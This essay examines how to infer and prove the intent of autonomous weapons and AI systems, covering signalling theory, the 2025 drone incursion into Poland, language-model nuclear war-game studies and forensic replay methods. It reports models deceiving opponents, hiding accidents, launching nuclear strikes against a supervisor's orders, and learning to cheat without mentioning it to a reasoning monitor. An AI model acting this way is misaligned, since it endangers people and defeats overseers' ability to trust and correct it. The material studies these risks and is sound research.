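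International humanitarian law forbids perfidy, which includes killing an enemy after posing as a civilian. But the rule applies only in armed conflict, and it doesn't prohibit an attacker from imitating a military aircraft on a routine patrol.

### Different goals, same conduct

A defender might hope to infer a system's goal by watching it for a long time. Computer scientists call the general version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which is a score for good outcomes. The inverse problem is to work out which reward would explain a system's behaviour.

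Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that more than one reward function usually fits a system's behaviour, even if the observer knows what the system would do in every situation and assumes that it behaves optimally. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no other behaviour would score higher. They had to add criteria to choose among the candidates, such as preferring rewards under which departing from the observed behaviour would greatly lower the score.

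Intent is hard to read from behaviour in practice because a few plausible goals can produce the same conduct. An armed drone that stays two miles from a foreign tanker for six hours may be escorting the tanker, watching it or waiting for permission to sink it. If the tanker does nothing in that time that would make the drone act differently under one goal than another, six more hours of the same would not help an observer tell which goal the drone has.

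Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse if the system might pursue its goals badly, because any behaviour can then be explained by many pairings of a goal with a way of pursuing it. A missile that lands in an empty field may have been aimed at the field by a competent crew, or at a nearby barracks by an incompetent one. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairings are about as simple as the sensible one. In one, the system wants the opposite of what it appears to want and always chooses the worst way to get it. To rule out such pairings, an observer needs assumptions that don't come from watching the behaviour.

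People nevertheless infer one another's intentions all the time, and courts rely on such inferences to convict. They can do this because they assume that other people want recognisable things and are reasonably competent at getting them. These assumptions are much less safe for a trained machine. The uncrewed patrol boat fired early to keep the water empty, a goal that nobody on the survey ship would have guessed and that its own admiral had not intended.

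The mathematical results don't rule out useful inference. A defender mostly needs to predict the next few minutes, and a system's record can support a prediction without revealing its goal. The defender can also create a situation in which the likely goals lead to different behaviour. If the tanker turns for home and another ship takes its place, a drone escorting the tanker should follow it, while a drone guarding the area should stay. A drone waiting to attack the tanker would also follow it, so this experiment separates only some of the possibilities. An update can make the whole record out of date overnight. Some experiments are also dangerous, because sending a boat straight at the drone to see how it reacts may look like an attack.

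Language models can describe their own intentions, but their statements in simulated crises may not match their actions.

### Signals an aggressor would not send

The owner of a peaceful system can try to show that it is peaceful, but announcing it achieves nothing, because an aggressor would make the same announcement. A signal can distinguish a defender from an aggressor only if an aggressor would lose more by sending it than he would gain from being trusted, while a defender would lose less than she would gain.

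Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to a defender, because it avoids an arms race, and 12 to an aggressor, because it can then attack an unprepared neighbour. The costs in the table are again invented.

| Signal | Cost to a defender | Cost to an aggressor | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring that the drones are defensive | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Keeping armed drones 100 miles from the border | 4 | 15 | Only the defender |
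| Giving the neighbour the drones' source code | 14 | 20 | Neither |

Only the withdrawal helps the neighbour tell a defender from an aggressor, because an aggressor who withdraws gives up the surprise his attack depends on, while a defender loses some reaction time. The source code would be the most informative thing to share, but an honest defender won't share it because the neighbour could use it to find weaknesses, so her refusal doesn't prove aggression.

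The result depends on the numbers. If the drones can fly back within an hour, an aggressor may lose only 3 by withdrawing them, and he will do it too. The signal would also fail if being trusted were worth 20 to him, as it might be on the eve of an attack. Nor is it enough for a signal to be expensive, since a defender and an aggressor would spend about the same on a large naval parade.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They distinguish four ways a signal can be costly. Each could be used for autonomous weapons, though the examples here are illustrations, not proposals from the report.

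- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that is embarrassing or politically damaging to break. A government could promise that its swarms will never fire first.
- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start and can't be recovered. A navy could build patrol drones with no mountings for weapons.
- **Instalment costs** continue for as long as the commitment does, as they would if a state hosted foreign observers at its drone bases every year.
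- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start, but the sender can recover them later through its own efforts. A military might choose software whose decisions people can interpret, accept worse performance at first, and gain from easier testing afterwards.

American policy on autonomy in weapons is at best a weak case of tying hands. Breaking a published directive might embarrass the Department of Defense, but the department wrote it and now has orders to review it every year. Outsiders also can't see whether anybody has kept a promise about software. A visible limit on the hardware is usually a better signal. Jervis mentions that before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, which are useful to a ship that is running away but nearly useless to one that is chasing. A drone with a fuel tank too small for it to reach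 the neighbour's cities offers a similar signal, as long as nobody can quickly fit a larger one.

Sending a drone instead of a crewed aircraft is also a signal, though an ambiguous one. CSIS asks whether an opponent will think the sender is less committed because no pilot is at risk. It cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones make coercion possible with less loss of life, money and reputation. If she is right, a drone near the border reveals less about its owner than a crewed aircraft would, because curious, careless and aggressive governments would all risk little by sending one.

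### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with several hundred drones, about 20 drones crossed into Poland. Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them. Polish prime minister Donald Tusk said the incursion was no mistake. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, and Belarus said electronic jamming had sent drones off course. President Trump thought it could have been a mistake.

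Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, perhaps because of a technical fault, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose without realising that it has crossed another state's red line. If jamming sent the drones off course, the incursion was accidental. If Russia sent them to test Polish air defences and expected no serious reaction, the incursion was deliberate, but any resulting crisis would have been inadvertent. A third possibility is that Russia deliberately attacked Poland.

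The design of the drones did little to show whether Russia meant to send them into Poland. Many were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood aircraft that Russia has used largely as decoys for Ukrainian air defences. Polish investigators reported no explosives in the drones they first examined. That made an attempt to bomb Poland less likely, but unarmed decoys are as suited to a deliberate probe as to a raid on Ukraine that went wrong. Investigators could also check for explosives only after the drones came down, because decoys are designed to look like armed drones on radar.

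The number of drones was better evidence. Stray drones had entered Poland before, but not in such numbers. If each drone had strayed because of a separate fault, 20 in one night would be an extraordinary coincidence. But jamming can affect many drones at once, so the number is much less surprising if the Belarusian account is right. This is the problem of the broken radio on a larger scale. The route raises the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann described, since the same flight path fits both drones sent to Poland and drones sent to Ukraine that went off course.

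Governments could reasonably disagree about the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both think that so many drones are four times as likely if Russia sent them on purpose as if they strayed. An analyst who had put the chance of Russia testing NATO in this way at 50 per cent would raise it to 80 per cent, while one who had put it at 10 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent. Poland's long experience of Russian pressure gave its government reasons to start from a higher figure than Washington did, so their public disagreement may have come more from their earlier views of Russia than from how they read the drone evidence.

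Most of Russia's signals revealed little about its intent, because an aggressor could just as easily issue a denial and offer talks, as the Russian defence ministry did. The warning from Belarus was stronger evidence against a planned attack. Poland's chief of the general staff, General Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed that the Belarusians had alerted Poland to drones heading its way. A state planning a surprise attack would not normally help its victim track the drones, though Belarus and Russia are separate governments and may not have had the same plan. Russia could have sent a more convincing signal by accepting limits on its later drone routes and keeping them well away from NATO's border. Instead, another drone entered Romania within days, and on 19 September Estonia reported three Russian fighters in its airspace, which Russia denied. These later events make carelessness or deliberate probing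 more likely than an isolated accident, but they don't show which of the two is the better explanation.

Poland didn't have to know whether the incursion was deliberate before it opened fire. A low threshold was reasonable because shooting down an uncrewed aircraft over Polish territory risked little, while letting an armed one through could have killed people. There was still some risk, and the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. Striking back at Russia would have required far more certainty, because a mistake could have started a war between nuclear powers. Poland instead asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which does not require its allies to decide that an armed attack has taken place.

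Gerbera drones generally follow a programmed route, so in principle the Russian officers responsible knew where they had sent them. If the drones had chosen their own routes, their training could also have led them to Poland without anyone deciding to send them there. Moscow could then have truthfully denied any plan, but it would still have needed its engineers to find out why the drones had turned west.

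## How do language models read and signal intent in simulated crises?

Polish investigators had only flight paths and wreckage to interpret, but researchers can also question a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. They can put one in charge of an imaginary country, ask what it expects its opponent to do and what it plans to do itself, and compare the answers with what happens. The results matter to militaries, which have been trying out such models as advisers since at least 2023.

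### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models, one at a time, in control of eight invented countries, with no human oversight. Some scenarios began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated early. Peaceful actions remained more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons, in no reliably predictable pattern. The models sometimes justified these moves as deterrence or as a necessary first strike. The study scored how far the countries escalated, but not whether a model correctly predicted its neighbours' moves or did what it had announced.

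Later in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Players recommended rules of engagement, then a response to what followed. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario shifted their answers. This experiment didn't test forecasts either.

Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones, including some built to reason at length before answering. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the newer models still took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and better reasoning didn't prevent this. They also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. In such a case, the commander's order would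 be poor evidence of what the system was going to do.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed a game that measures intent much more directly. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models went through the same steps:

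1. They assessed the situation, their own judgement and the opponent's credibility.
2. They predicted the opponent's next action.
3. They announced an action and chose one, and the two could differ.

Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Each option had a score that the models couldn't see. Diplomatic and conventional pressure scored up to 100, nuclear threats started at 125, the first nuclear strike scored 450, and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. Payne also gave any move at 125 or above a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally turning into one that was one to three steps higher, and only the side that made the move learned of the accident.

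| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast within 50 points of the opponent's action | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Forecast at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Own action within 50 points of the announcement | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Own action higher than announced by 50 points or more | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Own action lower than announced by 50 points or more | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

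These fairly high figures rely on a 50-point allowance, which is lenient at the bottom of the scale. A model that announced military exercises (40) and launched a full-scale assault (80) would count as doing what it signalled. Near the top, neighbouring options are often 100 points or more apart, so a one-step difference often counts as a mismatch.

This affects one of Payne's main findings, that Claude earned trust when little was at stake and then abused it. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time below 200 points, but only 27 per cent of the time between 200 and 500 points, where 70 per cent of its moves went further than announced. The spacing of the options probably explains some of that contrast. It can't explain all of it, because in one game Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward and instead threatened to destroy the opponent's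 cities. It is less clear whether Claude planned to deceive. Payne quotes a passage that he reads as Claude admitting the strategy, but there Claude compares its move with the one it expected from its opponent, not with its own announcement.

According to one of Payne's appendices, a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, together with the action it accompanied. An announcement could therefore build or ruin a reputation, but it couldn't warn the opponent about the move it described. Models also gave up nothing by making an announcement, so it was not a costly signal.

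### Surprises and accidents

The worst forecasts came when GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour. In games with no deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when whoever held more territory would win, it won six out of eight. Its opponents had often seen it hold back for most of the game. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would at most set off a demonstration blast, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might be hiding a real strike, then forecast only another threat.

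GPT-5.2's early conduct was consistent with both a cautious leader and one who would take great risks to avoid losing, and only the deadline made it possible to tell the two apart. Payne concedes that he can't fully isolate the effect of time, because the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all. The program privately notified each model when its own move had gone wrong and prompted it to consider telling its opponent. No model did, though Deeks would expect a responsible state to contact the victim immediately. Some models wrote that the confusion might help them.

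Their opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side had a "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human habit of blaming other people's character for things that circumstances caused. GPT-5.2 also seems to have made the opposite mistake. It attributed Claude's habit of going further than it had announced to "poor self-calibration", but Payne thinks this was a strategy. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between error and intent.

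However, the game gave the models little chance to do better. Its display labelled any large nuclear overshoot as an escalation "beyond stated intent" and kept the worst cases in a list of "significant past deceptions", which didn't distinguish accidents from lies. A nuclear-level move had at most a 15 per cent chance of going wrong, while Claude, deliberately or otherwise, exceeded most of its mid-level announcements. An opponent who assumed that Claude had overshot on purpose would usually have been right. The experiment shows that models didn't volunteer the truth about accidents, but not that they would have ignored evidence of an accident, because they never received any.

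Payne's paper sometimes records an accident as a decision. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Both games ended at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain the attacks. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne explains the accidents in the main text, yet writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. He had complete logs of both games, and a government would have far less information after a real incident.

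### Nuclear strikes as self-defence

Several passages Payne quotes from the models resemble claims of self-defence. GPT-5.2 described its tactical nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", which is close to the language of proportionality and international humanitarian law. Payne didn't count how often the models called their own escalation defensive.

Gemini launched its all-out attack on the fourth turn of a scenario about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly issued final warnings, which Gemini described as "rhetorical cover" for GPT-5.2's last preparations. This is an argument for anticipatory self-defence, and the briefing had practically supplied it by saying that the opponent might launch within hours and that failing to act first meant "certain destruction". Claude received the same kind of briefing in a game against Gemini, but it noticed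 that the intelligence it had was only "moderate with significant gaps" and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Claude's reading of the evidence was much easier to defend under the test of honest and reasonable mistake. Gemini's attack was on a civilian population, so no belief about the threat could have made it lawful under IHL.

### Did the game reward escalation?

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose one of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds the lack of concessions "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make it hard for models to give way, or that they treat every concession as fatal to their reputation.

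The scoring may be a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would normally lose ground, and the rules gave it no reward for avoiding a war. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, a leader was told that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". A senior researcher at RAND, an American think tank, also questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

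Payne replies to a related criticism that the Cold War setting steered the models. He argues that some recognisable history is useful, that each model played both leaders, and that the same briefings produced very different behaviour. The last point is a good one, since GPT-5.2 and Claude would have played alike if the briefings had dictated the outcome. But it doesn't answer the objection about scoring, because all three models played under the same rules and none of them conceded anything. The briefings also affected what the models wrote. They described one leader as cunning and unpredictable, so it is not very surprising that Gemini, playing him, called unpredictability a tool.

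Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. He also expected newer models to replace the ones he tested soon, and they have. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer reviewed.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a calmer game, in which two nuclear-armed countries faced a border crisis and the players set their own aims. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The organisers then gave one side tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Two runs are weak evidence, but they fit the suspicion that models escalate partly because they are told what counts as winning.

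War on the Rocks also argues that games between language models provide data about the models, not about the people who would run a real crisis. Payne agrees that his subject is machine psychology, but he hopes models could also help analysts explore human crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

### One model, several answers

Three later studies tested how the wording of the problem affected the decision. None of them measured forecasts of an opponent or reactions to accidents the way Payne did.

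*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models into a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland. Under a coercive framing, the rate of escalation rose from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent, and it rose for all eight models. In one game with this framing, the French model Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest escalation score in the archive while telling few detectable lies. It justified its moves by citing legal norms and institutions. A monitor that looked only for false statements would have missed the escalation, and a diplomat who read the statements but not the list of actions might have missed it too.

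The language a model reasons in can matter as much as the scenario. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final move of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. The study tested each model on three versions of the situation in four languages, 30 times each. In the version where its side was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

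Touchent then told Claude which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Faulty translation can't explain that difference, because the prompt was the same apart from the instruction. The instruction to reason in English didn't mention war, but the launch rate was 40 per cent without it and 93 per cent with it. Launching was always the winning move, and the opponent couldn't retaliate, so the test is weak evidence about deterrence. Touchent also presented it as a board game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons.

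The largest study is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios. They varied the wording and the country, and put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Actual use stayed below 2 per cent for every model.

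Models gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models often cited them. A model that expects countries to behave differently might also read a North Korean drone differently from an American one, but nobody tested that in this study.

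Another problem was that the models could only cooperate or refuse in the arms control scenarios. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. The researchers reply that, across all topics, their reviewers could match most of the models' alternatives to an existing option. Even so, a test with only two options would have counted some of those conditional offers as refusals.

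GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much depends on the design.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Up to 40 turns, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Deadline of 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | One last move, no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the version |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer, no score | Under 2% of escalation answers |

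The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a game but only one in a question. But GPT-5.2's willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on the deadline, the score and the opponent's ability to hit back, so the table doesn't support a single estimate of it. A government that wants to know how its own system will behave has to test it under the conditions in which it will be used.

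### Advising a commander and firing a weapon

These experiments are most relevant to models that advise people. If a naval staff asks a model whether an approaching drone is hostile and what to do about it, the answer may be one of several that the model would have given to the same question. Asking five times would at least reveal the disagreement, though consistent answers can still be bad advice. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The staff should be especially wary of a forecast that relies on the opponent's past restraint, and of any prompt that defines winning for the model.

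A human in charge may not catch these errors. Rivera and colleagues worry that officers who come to rely on a model will carry out its proposals with little thought, leaving the model in charge in practice. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that even systems far from the launch decision can give leaders false confidence in what they know. It may be safer to use models as RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* proposes, to help leaders explore how a crisis could develop before one happens.

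The results are much less informative about systems that fire weapons. In Payne's game, a model was always told exactly what its opponent had done and had to work out only why. An autonomous boat often has to identify what it has detected from a radar track or a sound within seconds. None of these experiments measured how often a model would fire at something that approached harmlessly. They also didn't test the software in existing weapons, such as a warship's close-in gun, which doesn't need to reason about what its opponent is thinking.

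A language model could still affect a weapon that it doesn't control. The players in Lamparth's experiment began by recommending rules of engagement, and a navy might one day ask a model to do the same for its uncrewed boats. If the model set the threshold for hostile intent too low, the boats would apply that threshold to every vessel they met, long after anyone had reviewed the model's reasoning.

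## What evidence can show afterwards why a system fired?

After an uncrewed boat fires on a harmless vessel, investigators have time that the vessel's crew did not. If the boat's owner cooperates, investigators can also rerun the same software in the same situation, changing one thing at a time. To treat the results as evidence of intent, they need a definition of intent that doesn't depend on what a machine thinks or feels.

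### Intention as a counterfactual

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if it had no effect on Rufus, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. He therefore intends to kill Rufus, while Sibella's death would be a side effect.

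Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this definition and apply it to trained AI systems. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

Suppose one of State B's underwater vehicles has just detected State A's warning shots. B's designers scored survival at 10 points and subtracted 2 points for launching a missile. The vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if it holds fire and a 90 per cent chance if it launches.

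- Holding fire is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- Launching is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.
- Holding fire would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the vehicle were as safe as launching would have made it.

The vehicle launches because launching scores 7 and holding fire scores 5. But if it could be just as safe without launching, holding fire would score higher than launching, so by this definition it launched in order to survive. The launch also makes a noise that nearby ships can hear. If only the noise were guaranteed without a launch, holding fire would still score 5, so the noise is a side effect.

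If something else had sunk A's vehicle first, B's vehicle would have been safe and would have had no reason to launch. The definition therefore counts the sinking as intended, because it was a means to survival rather than a side effect. Ward and colleagues want this result. In their example of a robot that fetches coffee, the robot intends every step it needs, including resisting anyone who tries to switch it off. So proof that B's vehicle intended to sink A's wouldn't settle whether it was defending itself. An investigator would have to find out whether the sinking served any purpose besides safety.

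### Replaying the encounter

Investigators seldom know exactly what a trained system values. Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test that doesn't require this knowledge, in which investigators guarantee the outcome the system may have been seeking and see whether it changes what it does. They apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player normally finds a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one program, it still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course. Like the first program, the patrol boat that learned to keep the water empty had learned something close to what its designers wanted but not quite the same.

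To apply the test to a weapon, investigators load the sonar, navigation and command data from one of B's vehicles into a copy of the software it was running. They first replay the recording unaltered. If the copy doesn't launch, something is missing or the software behaves randomly, and they have to resolve that before continuing. Then they remove the apparent threat from the recording, so that B's vehicle is safe but could still sink A's. The table shows what three kinds of system would do.

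| Change to the recording | Aims only to survive | Aims to sink A's vehicles | Returns any fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launches | Launches | Launches |
| The warning shots are deleted | Holds fire | Launches | Holds fire |
| The shots remain, but A's vehicles then withdraw | Holds fire | Launches | Launches |

B built its vehicles to follow the rule in the last column. In the second replay, that rule looks as defensive as a pure aim to survive. The two differ in the third replay, where B's vehicle launches at an opponent that is leaving. Force in self-defence has to be necessary, so this result would count against B even if nobody could agree on what the vehicle intended.

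The last column also fits a system that is looking for a pretext to sink A's vehicles. Judson, Elacqua and colleagues (2023), in *'Put the Car on the Stand'*, face a similar problem with a simulated car crash. An autonomous car enters a junction without the right of way while another car is signalling a turn, but the other car drives straight on and they collide. The autonomous car may have been reasonable, impatient or waiting for a chance to cause a crash that looked innocent. The investigators can put two questions to its code:

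1. Could a different turn signal have made it stay where it was?
2. If it had arrived first and the other car had not been signalling, would it have waited, perhaps to lure the other car into its path?

The answers are yes and no for a reasonable car, no and no for an impatient one, and no and yes for one that seeks crashes. Investigators could test B's vehicle the same way, by replaying the hours before the encounter and offering it an easy route around A's vehicles. If it still repeatedly went close enough to draw fire, its behaviour would be harder to justify.

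Judson and colleagues' tool can also check a whole range of situations at once. It translates the program into logic and works out whether at least one of those situations, or every one, leads to a given decision. An investigator could ask whether B's vehicle would launch after any shot that landed between 100 and 1,000 metres away. The tool analyses all the code that ran, because the fault may lie outside the trained model. The analysis takes far more computation than ordinary testing and could be impractical for a large system.

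When one recording is inconclusive, investigators can grade the evidence. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare what a system did with the best and worst it could have done to bring about an event. If P is the probability of the event given how the system actually behaves, their score is

(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

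Suppose B's vehicle could have made the chance of sinking A's vehicle anything from 10 to 90 per cent, and its actual behaviour made it 82 per cent. The score is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9, which is strong evidence that B's vehicle was acting to sink A's. If the possible range had been only 88 to 90 per cent, its decisions would hardly have mattered and the result would be "not enough evidence". Investigators would then add altered scenarios and average the results. But a vehicle that was only trying to survive might also get a high score for sinking, which is the same limitation the definition has.

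### Where a replay misleads

Some software makes random choices, as language models usually do, so a single replay proves little. If 1,000 unaltered replays produce 900 launches and 1,000 replays without the shots produce 20, the shots clearly made a launch more likely. If the unaltered replays produce only three launches, the real launch was a rare event and may have had little purpose. Working out what would have happened on that particular occasion is harder. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes a way to estimate this by comparing the meaning of an agent's actions rather than its exact wording.

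Missing context is a problem even for predictable software. B's vehicle may have spent weeks at sea and received reports that jamming often comes before an attack. A replay of the last ten minutes would leave out those reports. The recording also can't show how A's vehicles would have responded to a different move, so it becomes less useful once a decision in the replay differs from the original.

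The software may also have changed since the incident. A responsible navy will want to correct the fault quickly, but if it overwrites the old version, a later replay will test the repaired software instead of the version that fired. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreates the conditions of real incidents involving AI agents, but with different models from the ones involved. Using substitutes can show that the conditions are dangerous, but not why the original agents acted as they did.

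Editing a recording can also change more than the investigators intended. Ward and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, deleting gunfire from a sonar recording could leave an unnatural silence, and the vehicle might hold fire because its software treats the silence as a sensor fault.

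Even a perfect replay shows only the vehicle's goal-directed behaviour. Investigators can learn something about the commander's order by changing it, as *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does with the instructions to a language-model controller. But replay can't show whether the designers wanted the behaviour they got. Judson and colleagues leave open how to weigh apparent intent caused by a software fault against documents showing that the owner wanted something else.

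### Which records to trust most

There is no agreed ranking of this evidence. The order below starts with the records that investigators need for everything else and can most easily check against other sources.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor and command logs | What the system detected and what people ordered | The owner can edit them |
| 2. The exact software version | How the system responds to the logged data, and to altered data | It is secret and easily overwritten |
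| 3. Training objectives and rules of engagement | What designers rewarded and commanders allowed | The system may have learned something else |
| 4. Reasoning written by a language model | Considerations that the model may have used | It may omit the one that mattered |
| 5. Readings of internal activations | Signs of what the model was representing | They are hard to interpret |

The first two are much more useful together, because a replay needs both. The third is the best evidence of what people wanted. If B's training files showed that the system earned points for every foreign vessel sunk, B could hardly call the launch an accident, whatever its published policy.

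A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of why a system fired, because it can omit something that changed the model's answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. Similarly, a model advising a warship might write that a drone was approaching fast but omit that the drone's nationality had changed its answer. Investigators could check for this by rerunning the case with a different nationality.

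A system's written reasoning can still reveal a good deal about why it acted. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of one kind of cheating on programming tasks, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent. But when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A navy that trained its systems to write reassuring explanations might similarly teach them to leave out the real reasons for firing, even if it wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

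A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, built probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of a model's deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies. They still considered the probes inadequate as a robust defence against deception. Investigators would have few known cases of aggressive intent in weapons on which to train a probe. Unless the weapon had stored its activations, they would also need both the logs and the original software to reproduce them.

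Access to these records can make a motive easier to find. In one small contest, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

A real case followed in August 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish why OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems. The agents' messages and reasoning provided plenty of evidence about motive, but *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that METR's and the two companies' accounts of the motive still differ. The investigators didn't have time to read all the material themselves, so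 they relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

### When the accused state holds the records

OpenAI invited investigators in, but a government accused of sinking a foreign ship may not want to. It holds the logs, the software and the training files, and it has a motive to edit them if they are damaging. Even if the records would clear the government, an enemy could learn from them how to deceive its weapons. Putting the burden of proof on the system's owner encourages it to produce records, but doesn't ensure that they are genuine.

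A refusal to share the records is also weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 90 per cent of aggressors would refuse, but so would 70 per cent of states whose weapons had malfunctioned. A victim who first thought the two explanations equally likely should put the chance of aggression at only about 56 per cent after a refusal.

In Deeks's case of the poisoned fleet, State A might have to share forensic data with State C to show that State B had corrupted the vehicles. But a state that had attacked on purpose would also want to blame a hacker.

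C could check part of A's account against its own evidence. Its navy may have radar and sonar recordings, and the wreckage may show where the missiles struck. If A hands over its logs before it knows what C recorded, C's evidence may contradict any false entries. Tamper-evident records would also help, if the vehicles kept them. But C has no independent record of what happened inside A's software or of the data A used to train it.

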